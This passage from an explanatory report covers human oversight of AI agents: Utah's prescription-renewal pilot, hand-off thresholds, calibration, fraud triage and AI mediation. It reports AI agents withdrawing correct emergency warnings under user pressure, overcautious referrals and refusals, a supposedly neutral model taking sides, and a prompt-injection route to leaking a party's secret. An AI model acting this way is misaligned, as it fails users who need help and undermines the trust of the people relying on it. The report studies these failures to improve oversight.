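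The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. They used the information the agent had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so they could miss a problem the agent had never asked about. They may also have relied too much on its recommendation, as reviewers of AI drafts often do. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. In March, a critique summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that nobody had planned an independent evaluation, though the state has since begun one.

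*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. We would expect this if the agent were about as good as a physician. But if physicians often disagree about renewals, matching their rate of agreement is not a demanding test.

Later data show that the agent had taken over little of the work. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most, according to figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic reports. That share is far below the 72% in the first results, probably because the two figures count different things. Many requests may have ended before the agent made any recommendation, for example because the patient could not verify a prescription or wanted a drug that was not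 on the list.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can respond to the overly cautious referrals by adjusting the system to approve more renewals. The state is less eager for that change, and its data sheet, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. An adjustment that approved more of the nine renewals referred needlessly would probably also approve some of the 19 referred with good reason. The agreement rates from phase one would also no longer describe the system in use. Schedule B calls for Doctronic to keep improving the agent but does not require a return to an earlier phase after a change. An operator that stages a decision in this way should repeat some of the advance review whenever it changes the model or the referral threshold.

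### Fitting the decision to the available information

Even a physician who checked every renewal could not correct for information that both the physician and the agent lacked. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before the agent renews a prescription.

The pharmacy record from Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full health record may also contain:

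- laboratory results, such as tests of kidney and liver function
- blood pressure and heart rate over time
- diagnoses that the patient might not mention, such as bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant
- allergies and bad reactions to earlier drugs
- notes from hospital stays and specialists
- a doctor's own concerns, for instance that the patient is not taking the drug or is passing it on

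For example, a specialist may have told the man who takes lisinopril to stop, while the pharmacy record still lists his prescription as active. The agent would then have to rely on him to mention the change. At a meeting in May, Alan Smith, the chair of the state's medical board, raised the same worry about patients who leave out part of their history, intentionally or not.

The Office replied to this concern partly by comparing the agent with existing practice. Telehealth services often renew prescriptions without seeing a patient's earlier records, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. But the Office conceded that the comparison is limited. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them, and an emergency physician can examine them. The agent does neither, and it handles long-term treatment, where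 changes in a patient's health over time matter most.

The Office considered three options. Under option A, the agent could renew a drug only if Doctronic had retrieved the patient's health record or the patient had agreed to a free remote appointment. Under option B, Doctronic would have to recommend one or the other, but patients could decline both and give a reason. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged. The Office recommended B because it feared that A would shut out the people the pilot could help most, including those without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. The reasons patients gave for declining would also show what prevents record sharing.

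The Office's other argument for B was that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most, so requiring the record would add only a little safety. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

When an agent lacks information, other operators can likewise supply it or take away the decisions that depend on it. A benefits office could let its agent confirm that a payment will continue unchanged when the claimant's reported income matches her employer's payroll data. The office could send self-employed claimants, for whom it has no such data, to a caseworker. The agent would then help fewer people, but it would not have to recognise when it had too little information.

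In Utah, however, the list was not narrow enough to do all the work that the Office assigned to it. Among the laboratory results that a pharmacy record lacks, the memorandum itself mentions kidney tests for patients on metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests for patients on statins. Metformin and several statins are on the list. The Office also proposed extra rules for some of the riskier drugs that remained, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about them:

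- **Blood thinners.** Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent should ask about signs of bleeding, symptoms that could indicate bleeding in the brain, new drugs that interact, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. The first renewal should last 30 days. The patient should see a physician at about day 90, a physician should review the case twice a year after that, and current laboratory results should be on file before any release.
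- **Steroids.** The agent should never renew a short course in which the dose tapers off. Patients who take prednisone long term should see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter, to check their blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic. Doctronic should have a basic blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and the patient should see a physician at day 90.
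- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heartbeats. The Office proposed removing it from the list, along with similar drugs.

For blood thinners and chlorthalidone, these rules bring back some of the information that the narrow list was supposed to make unnecessary. The correction is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that the list alone could compensate for missing records. Rules written drug by drug can also leave gaps. The memorandum does not name ticagrelor, although Schedule C places it in the same class as the three blood thinners the memorandum names.

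The state later removed one drug, clarified the process for certain others and improved the requirements on health records, according to its slides. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, such as the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Good results on the present list would be weak evidence for adding them, because the Office justified the agent's limited information on the grounds that such drugs were excluded.

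### The medical board's objection

The sharpest opposition came from the state's own Medical Licensing Board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

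Part of this objection would hold even if the agent never made a mistake. Many physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may then find a problem unrelated to the drug. An agent that renews the prescription correctly removes that reason. Schedule B preserves some of these visits by limiting the number of renewals, but it leaves the limit for each drug to the accepted standard of care.

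The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that practising physicians had reviewed the design before launch and suggested many changes, and that it could modify or cancel the pilot if the agent fell short of safety benchmarks. It also invited the board to help review the data. This answers the fear of immediate harm, but the board was mainly concerned about renewals that no physician reviews, which would begin only later. The agreement sets no pass marks, so the state's assurance about safety benchmarks is hard to evaluate.

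The state has a serious argument for the pilot. The Office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and some patients wait weeks or months for an appointment. But quick renewals can address only part of that problem. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of it to difficulty in getting a prescription, and his examples include cost as well as a lack of refills. About three months into the pilot, the Office wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

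On 21 May, the Utah Medical Board (2026) voted unanimously to ratify its letter and to hold a joint meeting with the AI office. The board and the office have since set up a working group. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but about a month later the pilot was still in phase one.

### New pilots and a draft law

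Utah has also approved other companies, including Legion Health. Its agent may renew maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances. It must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, among other things. For this pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the agent to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's early results would not meet the 98% requirement, even on the more generous count of 97%.

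Nolla Health's pilot, which began in September 2026, goes further by letting an agent issue first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician must approve each prescription before it is issued for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. Starting a treatment is a bigger decision than continuing one, but Nolla's agent can choose only from pre-approved treatments and does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. A mistake should therefore usually do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

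The state has also approved August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Neither had started by early October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three new pilots could eventually run without a human reviewing each case. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

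Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned early on of "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI quickly leads to much wider use. Utah's record partly fits her warning. The state approved the new pilots before Doctronic had completed phase one, so it could not yet know how well staged review works. But each company has its own limits, and Legion's pass marks are stricter than anything in the first agreement.

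Federal law may be a greater obstacle, because a state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration approval. Doctronic's executives declined to tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah's AI office posted on 24 November for the 2027 session. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking after release, would not count, so phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot would not meet the definition. Phase one could also fail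 if physicians had too many cases, or too little time or information, to judge each one. Agents that act without meaningful review could operate only under a sandbox agreement.

The draft law also addresses liability for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the AI office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap. Under the draft law, no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability, and patients could sue whoever controls an agent that acts before a clinician reviews its output. Anyone who can in practice configure, constrain or disable the system counts as controlling it, so a hospital that sets an agent's limits might be liable for its decisions along with the developer.

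## Deciding when to pass a case to a person

Any agent that refers some of its cases, as Doctronic's does, needs a rule for choosing them that weighs needless hand-offs against missed ones.

### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the chance that a case needs a person, C_miss the cost of keeping a case that needed one, and C_false the cost of handing off a case that did not. Keeping the case costs p × C_miss on average, and handing it off costs (1 − p) × C_false. The agent should therefore hand off when

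p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The rule also has a long history in medicine. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains that if missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, the procedure is worthwhile when the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

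Suppose the benefits office considers a missed hand-off 50 times as bad as a needless one. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. For cases right at the threshold, the office would make about 50 needless hand-offs for every necessary one, and it should accept this because it considers a missed hand-off so much worse.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a slightly different threshold, C_false / C_miss, because it counts staff time as a cost of every hand-off, including the necessary ones. The two versions almost agree when a miss is 50 times as costly as an unnecessary hand-off, but when it is only twice as costly, this version gives 50% and the other gives 33%.

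The harm done by a mistake also varies from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that must cover fraudulent card payments may be right to refuse a very large payment even if it is probably legitimate. A fraud agent could likewise have a lower threshold for passing a case to a person when the customer has lost £20,000 than when they have lost £20. A needless hand-off does more harm when the queue is long, because it delays somebody who does need a person.

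### Why a model's stated confidence is a poor guide

Asking the model for its confidence is the easiest way to estimate p, but the result is usually its confidence in its answer, which is a different quantity. A bank's agent may correctly identify a case as a scam report, with 99% confidence, when the customer has just lost her savings and needs to talk to a person.

Chatbots' reports of their own confidence are also often uninformative. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had chatbots rate the urgency of psychiatric cases and state their confidence. The chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they failed to recognise, so an operator could not use these ratings to set a 2% threshold.

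Models' numerical estimates of their confidence are sometimes better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on four-choice questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% scores 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of the 15 did worse than random guessing.

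DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or flag a comment as toxic. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions. They also differed in how readily they escalated cases to a person. GPT-5-mini decided about half its cases itself when its accuracy was only 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. An operator that swapped one for the other would change when cases are passed to a person, even if the prompt stayed the same.

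GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about escalation rose from 65% to 87% when researchers told it that an error was four times as bad as escalating and let it reason for longer. A small model that they fine-tuned to calculate expected losses made almost no mistakes. But each case in these tests came with an estimate of how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that estimate, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84%. Models can learn to apply the rule, but the operator still needs a way to estimate how accurate each prediction is likely to be.

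A model's stated confidence can still help to rank cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates were far too high, but when a problem it solved was compared with one it did not, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. An operator can therefore use the estimates to rank cases without treating them as true probabilities, and choose the cut-off that would have minimised its losses on past cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether the first one is right, using stated confidence as one of several inputs.

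Either method needs records of cases the agent should have handed off but did not, and these are rare. If 2% of the cases an agent keeps need a person, about one in eight random samples of 100 kept cases will contain none of them.

### NatWest's fraud triage agent

NatWest, a British bank, built an agent to replace the phone menu that sorts reports of suspicious payments. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent asks the customer questions in a chat, summarises the facts and labels the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. In British banking, fraud usually means that somebody else made the payment, and a scam means that somebody tricked the customer into making it. The bank sends each type to a different team. The agent can label a case inconclusive instead of guessing.

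The agent runs on other companies' models without extra training. Its prompt has four parts: "Role" (its identity and goals), "Instructions" (its standards of behaviour), "Workflow" (the order of its questions) and "Don'ts" (prohibitions and professional boundaries). These limits are only requests to the model, so NatWest added guard models that check messages to and from the agent.

A separate "digression agent" checks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to leave the chat. If it finds any, it refers the customer to another channel, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Using a separate agent is sensible because a model that is trying to establish the date of a payment may overlook the customer's state of mind.

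NatWest had no labelled chats to test on, so the researchers built "digital twins", language models that played customers. Each twin's prompt combined the transcript of a real phone call with details of the customer and the transactions. On about 3,000 such cases, the agent classified more accurately than the phone menu with every model tested, with gains from 20.0% with Claude Sonnet 3 to 30.6% with GPT-5. When the bank's experts played the customers, the average gain was 16.0%.

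Atreya and colleagues do not give the underlying accuracy, so these gains are hard to interpret. If the menu sorted 60% of cases correctly, a 30.6% improvement would bring accuracy to 78% if the gain is relative, or 91% if it is in percentage points.

The hand-off agent scored above 90% for both precision and recall. Suppose 200 of 10,000 customers need a person. At 90%, the agent finds 180 of them, misses 20 and makes 20 needless hand-offs. If one miss does as much harm as 50 needless hand-offs, the bank should accept up to 500 more needless hand-offs to catch ten of the missed customers. Such high precision therefore suggests that the agent is too reluctant to hand off. The test also relied on set trigger phrases, which a frightened customer may never use.

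Atreya and colleagues had both experts and GPT-4.1 rate conversations. The model agreed with the experts 79–92% of the time on things like factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Random yes-or-no ratings would agree half the time. The researchers suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases, which are the ones where a hand-off matters most.

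The simulated customers, or twins, are based on phone calls in which customers spoke to the bank, so they probably under-represent people who gave up in the menu or who write very differently from how they speak. Simulated users also tend to be unrealistically cooperative unless their instructions prevent it, as Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) note in *SIM-UT*. Nor can a twin show whether a real customer would ring another number if told to. Atreya and colleagues describe the agent as deployed, but all their results come from simulations and staff tests.

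### Sorting emergencies from minor complaints

Researchers have tested medical triage more than any other kind, and their results vary widely. In a small 2025 test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. It rated 52% of emergencies too low and 65% of home-care cases too high. The 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, two about an asthma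 attack and two about a complication of diabetes. In a supplementary test with classic emergencies such as stroke, the chatbot missed none.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the 60 cases on six other models. On the four emergencies, the models chose too low a level in 17% of answers with the original prompt, which demanded a single letter and banned questions. When patients' messages sounded natural and the models could answer freely, the figure was 50%. In every free answer counted as too low, the model recommended care the same day, which the scale ranked below an emergency. The researchers conclude that much of the original failure rate depends on the format. The criticism is fair, but telling someone who is struggling to breathe to get care today is still different from telling them to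 get it now. An operator should test its agent in the format the agent will use, especially if software needs a single label to route the case.

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases, each with all the relevant facts in one message. The chatbots missed 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of their errors were overcautious. Real users reveal facts gradually, so Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) released each case in *CARE-Bench* in up to three stages and scored the advice at every stage. When the right step was to ask for more information, 11 models with a short safety prompt did so only 33.5% of the time. They mostly recommended a routine appointment instead. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer chatbots on respiratory questions. The studies define errors differently, so their rates are only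 roughly comparable.

| Test | Serious cases rated too low | Milder cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 52% of emergencies | 65% of home-care cases |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 5.5% of emergencies | About 61% of non-emergencies |
| Hua and colleagues, with the safety prompt | 10–57% of urgent cases, depending on the model | 15–68% of cases that did not yet call for a clinician |
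| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* | 8–22% of high-risk cases | 5–7% of all answers |

Which model is best depends partly on how common urgent cases are. In the test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 missed 5 of 51 urgent cases and needlessly recommended a clinician in 70 of 123 others. Gemini Pro missed 19 and made 18 needless recommendations. At these rates, GPT-5.5 is the better choice if a miss is at least four times as bad as a needless referral. But suppose only 2% of an operator's users have an urgent problem and none of the rest need a clinician. With the same error rates, GPT-5.5 would be better only if a miss were about 75 times as bad.

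Evidence from triage tools in actual primary care is less alarming. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that the tools underestimated the urgency of 2–17% of cases and overestimated it in 8–29%, and no study reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. In one study, only 60% of users given overcautious advice intended to follow it, so needless referrals may also lead people to ignore necessary ones.

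### Users in crisis

Chatbots now almost always refer a user who explicitly mentions suicide to outside help. In a September 2026 test of 17 chatbots, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* found such a referral in the first reply of 99.7% of conversations. The chatbots differed in what they did after the user declined. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot stopped referring sooner. Chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 later replies, but in only 2% of those did they ask what was keeping the user from seeking it.

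A referral can also be too vague to use. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations with users in crisis. Clinicians wrote the conversations and listed the points that a good reply to each should cover. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one of the resources or safety steps that the clinician had specified. In most of those conversations the model still offered some route to human help, but in 5.5% it offered none.

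Automatic safeguards can respond to the wrong details. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 16 variants of a description of a patient with suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared every time. When they added normal laboratory results to the description, it never appeared. In further tests, the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had. AI can also escalate too many cases. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, recommended hospital for every veteran, whatever their risk.

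Users may also persuade an agent to withdraw a correct warning. Mittal and colleagues tested three health agents on WhatsApp: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for diabetes and lifestyle in Kenya, and one for respiratory screening in India. Simulated users reported an emergency, then played it down without adding any medical facts. One simulated user, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less, and the agent told her to get urgent care. When she remarked that babies sleep a lot, it replied that a couple of small movements "can be normal". At first, the Kenyan agent maintained its advice in two of nine such scenarios. After changes to the prompts and the surrounding software, it did so in all nine.

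The estimate of p in the rule should not fall just because the user hopes nothing is wrong. The operator can enforce this by having software record the alarm and keep it open until a person clears it.

### Hand-offs that fail after the trigger

An agent can recognise that a case needs a person and still fail to connect the user with one. If an agent detects 90% of such cases and 60% of those users reach a person, only 54% of the users who need a person reach one. Raising the detection rate to 95% would add three percentage points, while raising the connection rate from 60% to 80% would add 18.

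Staff may be unavailable when an agent needs to pass on a case. Hua and colleagues cite an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. Operators should give the agent the office's hours so that it doesn't promise a caseworker when the office is closed, and they need somewhere else to send urgent cases at those times.

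The software can also cut the user off before a person takes over. When the Kenyan agent referred a case to a clinician, the software ended the session and returned the user to the main menu. One simulated user's next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, therefore went to that menu. In another case, the agent raised an alarm about a new mother's blood pressure, and the session closed when she politely acknowledged it. Mittal and colleagues report that rewriting the prompt did not fix these faults. The developers changed the software so that a session cannot close while a serious concern is open and referrals go into a queue for a human operator.

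Often the agent gives only a phone number. *SCOPE* (2026), which tests customer service agents, defines escalation strictly. A transfer to a live person counts, as does a ticket that a specialist will handle or a promise that a person will get in touch. A phone number, email address or general support page does not. By this standard, NatWest's agent would fail whenever it only told a customer which line to ring. The distinction matters because few people make the call. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* notes that when people searching online about suicide see a crisis line's number, only a minority ring it.

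When a person takes over a case, they need to know what has happened. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how commercial products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce pass on the conversation or a summary of it, but found no evidence that anybody had tested whether the recipient understood the case. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over unfinished work from other agents, so its evidence is indirect. Short notes sometimes covered the general situation but left out the one warning that mattered, while full records contained so much detail that useful evidence was hard to find. A benefits office could give its caseworkers a short summary that starts with the reason for the hand-off, followed by the user's own words.

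An agent that waits for signs of anger may hand off a case too late for a person to repair much. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent and took over when it struggled. The workers preserved the quality of service when software called them in for a problem beyond the agent's abilities. When it called them in because the customer was already upset, they were less successful, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer's frustration had set in, did better.

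### When a topic limit blocks an emergency

People sometimes report emergencies in messages that fall outside the permitted topic. A pregnant woman discussing her diet with the Kenyan agent may mention a headache and blurred vision, which can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A guard model that permits only food and exercise would classify that message as off topic. If the guard runs first, the main model never receives the message, and the woman gets the standard reply that the service can only help with diet.

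An agent can score well on scope and still fail a user. The South African agent had to decline questions unrelated to ears and hearing, and avoid giving diagnoses. Over three rounds of changes, its adherence to scope rose from 84% to 100% with ChatGPT as the underlying model. But in one test after the changes, a parent described symptoms of meningitis in a child who had had an ear infection. The agent followed the ban on diagnosis, refusing seven times to say whether the parent could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

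Other input limits carry the same risk. NatWest's filter blocks messages that are not in English, but a customer in distress may well switch to her first language. Atreya and colleagues do not report what a customer sees when her message is blocked. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, describes a study in which safeguards ended therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

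The operator should therefore check every message for an emergency before applying any topic or language limit, and let an alarm override the fallback reply. This check will produce many false alarms, because emergencies are rare in a service about diets or deposits. But the agent can respond to an alarm by adding the emergency number to its reply, without fully handing off the case. Adding the number needlessly does almost no harm, so the same formula gives a threshold far below 2% for doing so. The housing charity could show the number at the slightest sign of danger and interrupt an adviser only when the danger seems more likely.

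## Limiting an agent that mediates between people

A mediating agent has two or more users whose interests conflict, whereas a benefits adviser or a fraud agent helps one person at a time. Each user may confide facts that the others must not learn, and the agent must not take sides or impose a result.

Even accurate information can favour one side. The housing charity's tenancy adviser exists to help tenants, so it can tell a tenant that her landlord may not charge her the full price of a new carpet to replace an old one. A mediating agent that told only the tenant would be acting as her adviser against the landlord. It can avoid this by giving both of them the same explanation in the same words.

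### A deposit dispute

Suppose a deposit protection scheme offers an agent that mediates by text. A landlord wants to keep £600 of a former tenant's deposit because of a stained carpet, and the tenant offers him £100. In a private chat, he tells the agent he would settle for £250. In her own chat, the tenant says she would give up as much as £350 to end the argument. Both would accept any sum from £250 to £350, but neither knows this, and each would bargain harder if they knew the other's limit.

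In the simplest design, one model reads both chats, and the system prompt instructs it to keep each party's secrets. This is only an asked-for limit. The tenant may ask for the landlord's minimum or for a summary of his position, and the model has to keep the £250 secret each time. It must also avoid hints, such as saying that the landlord may be flexible. A prompt injection in an uploaded receipt could also make it reveal the figure.

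The operator can instead give each party a separate context, so the model reads only that party's conversation when it replies to them. If the landlord wants to make an offer, the agent drafts a message and the software shows it to him. Once he approves it, the software copies exactly that text into the tenant's conversation. Nothing the tenant writes can make the agent reveal the £250, because the figure isn't in her context, but the landlord can still give it away by approving a careless message.

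However, no part of this system has both limits, so it cannot detect that a deal is possible. The parties might exchange offers of £500 and £150 and then give up. The operator could send the two limits to ordinary code that reports only whether they overlap. But this code cannot discover that the landlord would take less money if the tenant collected her old sofa from the flat. To find such trades, a model needs information about what both sides want.

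### What a proposal gives away

Proposals can leak a party's limit even when the contexts are separate. If the code proposes the midpoint of the two limits, it will suggest £300. A tenant who knows the rule can double the proposal and subtract her own limit, which gives 2 × £300 − £350 = £250, the landlord's secret limit. If the code rounded its proposals to the nearest £100, she would learn only that his limit was between about £150 and £350.

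A predictable rule also rewards lying. If the landlord claimed that his minimum was £350, the proposal would rise to £350. But if he claimed £400, the code would find no overlap and the deal would fail.

Repeated questions are another source of leaks. If the tenant can ask the agent whether the landlord would take a particular sum, four yes-or-no answers can narrow a £600 range to less than £40. The agent should therefore pass her offers to the landlord and never use what he has confided to answer them itself. When the agent makes a proposal, each party can reply privately, and the software can show only whether both accepted. A party who refuses then does not find out whether the other was willing.

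In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a way to reduce the bargaining value of private information before anyone shares it. They had 344 people negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain in pairs. In one group, once a pair had agreed on a deal, an agent running on GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. A second agent read both interviews and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both people accepted it. A buyer who urgently needs the domain would hide this while negotiating the price, but can mention it more safely once the seller can't raise the price without the buyer's consent.

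Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and mostly added other terms, such as those for payment and transfer. Participants rated the fairness of their final agreement at 5.55 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.84 in the group without an agent. Some of this difference may come from the extra attention participants received in the interview, which the other group did not have.

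This approach would help less with the carpet, where the dispute is mostly about the sum. Confidentiality is also still needed, because the second agent reads both interviews and the terms it proposes can reveal what it read. For example, a proposal to complete the sale within two days suggests that somebody is in a hurry.

The operator also has to keep confidences from its own staff. If mediation fails and the scheme's adjudicator decides the case, the file should leave out the private chats. An adjudicator who reads that the landlord would take £250 may see little reason to award him more, so the landlord could lose out by being frank. A bank's fraud specialist, by contrast, needs a full hand-off that includes what the customer told the agent.

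### From rewording to ruling

Operators can let a mediating agent do anything from changing a message's tone to deciding the case. Three systems cover most of this range: LLMediator, a research prototype; the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground in political discussions; and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

| What the agent does | System | Who can stop a mistake |
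|---|---|---|
| Rewords a party's message | LLMediator (2023) | The sender |
| Summarises each side's case | AI arbitrator (2025) | The parties, who check the summaries |
| Proposes terms or a joint statement | LLMediator's experimental mode, Habermas Machine (2024) | The parties, who can reject it |
| Drafts a ruling | AI arbitrator | The human arbitrator |
| Rules | None of the three | A court, on narrow grounds |

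#### LLMediator

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a GPT-4 prototype that scans messages for inflammatory words and offers the sender a calmer version. The sender can use that version, edit it or send the original. The researchers chose this design because automatic rewriting could cause misunderstandings and attribute words to people that they didn't write.

Their own examples show the risk is real. In one, a sender ends a friendship over an unpaid loan, but the calmer version begins its request "As friends, let's discuss". In another, the sender writes that on 3 April he told a neighbour about an overhanging tree. In the new version, he noticed the tree on that date, so he loses his evidence that the neighbour knew. An angry sender might approve such a change without spotting it.

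LLMediator can also draft messages for a human mediator. The model is instructed to stay neutral, but it did not always do so. In a dispute over a camera that broke in the post, the mediator asked it to draft a message requesting details of the camera. It also wrote to the seller that part of the responsibility lay in the packaging. Westermann and colleagues acknowledge that this could be taking a side. A human mediator could delete the sentence, but the parties would have received it in the experimental mode, where the model writes to them directly.

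#### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each person first writes an opinion in private. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them, based on that person's opinion. The software combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. The participants then rank the top statements themselves and write private critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again.

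When participants compared the system's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Group agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points after mediation. It did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which is long out of date.

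Unlike the deposit agent, the Habermas Machine is meant to share the substance of what people tell it. Writing in private protects participants from social pressure, but in a group of five, the others may guess whose objection changed the statement.

#### The AI arbitrator

An arbitrator's ruling, called an award, binds the parties. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) made its AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes in which documents are the only evidence (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases*.

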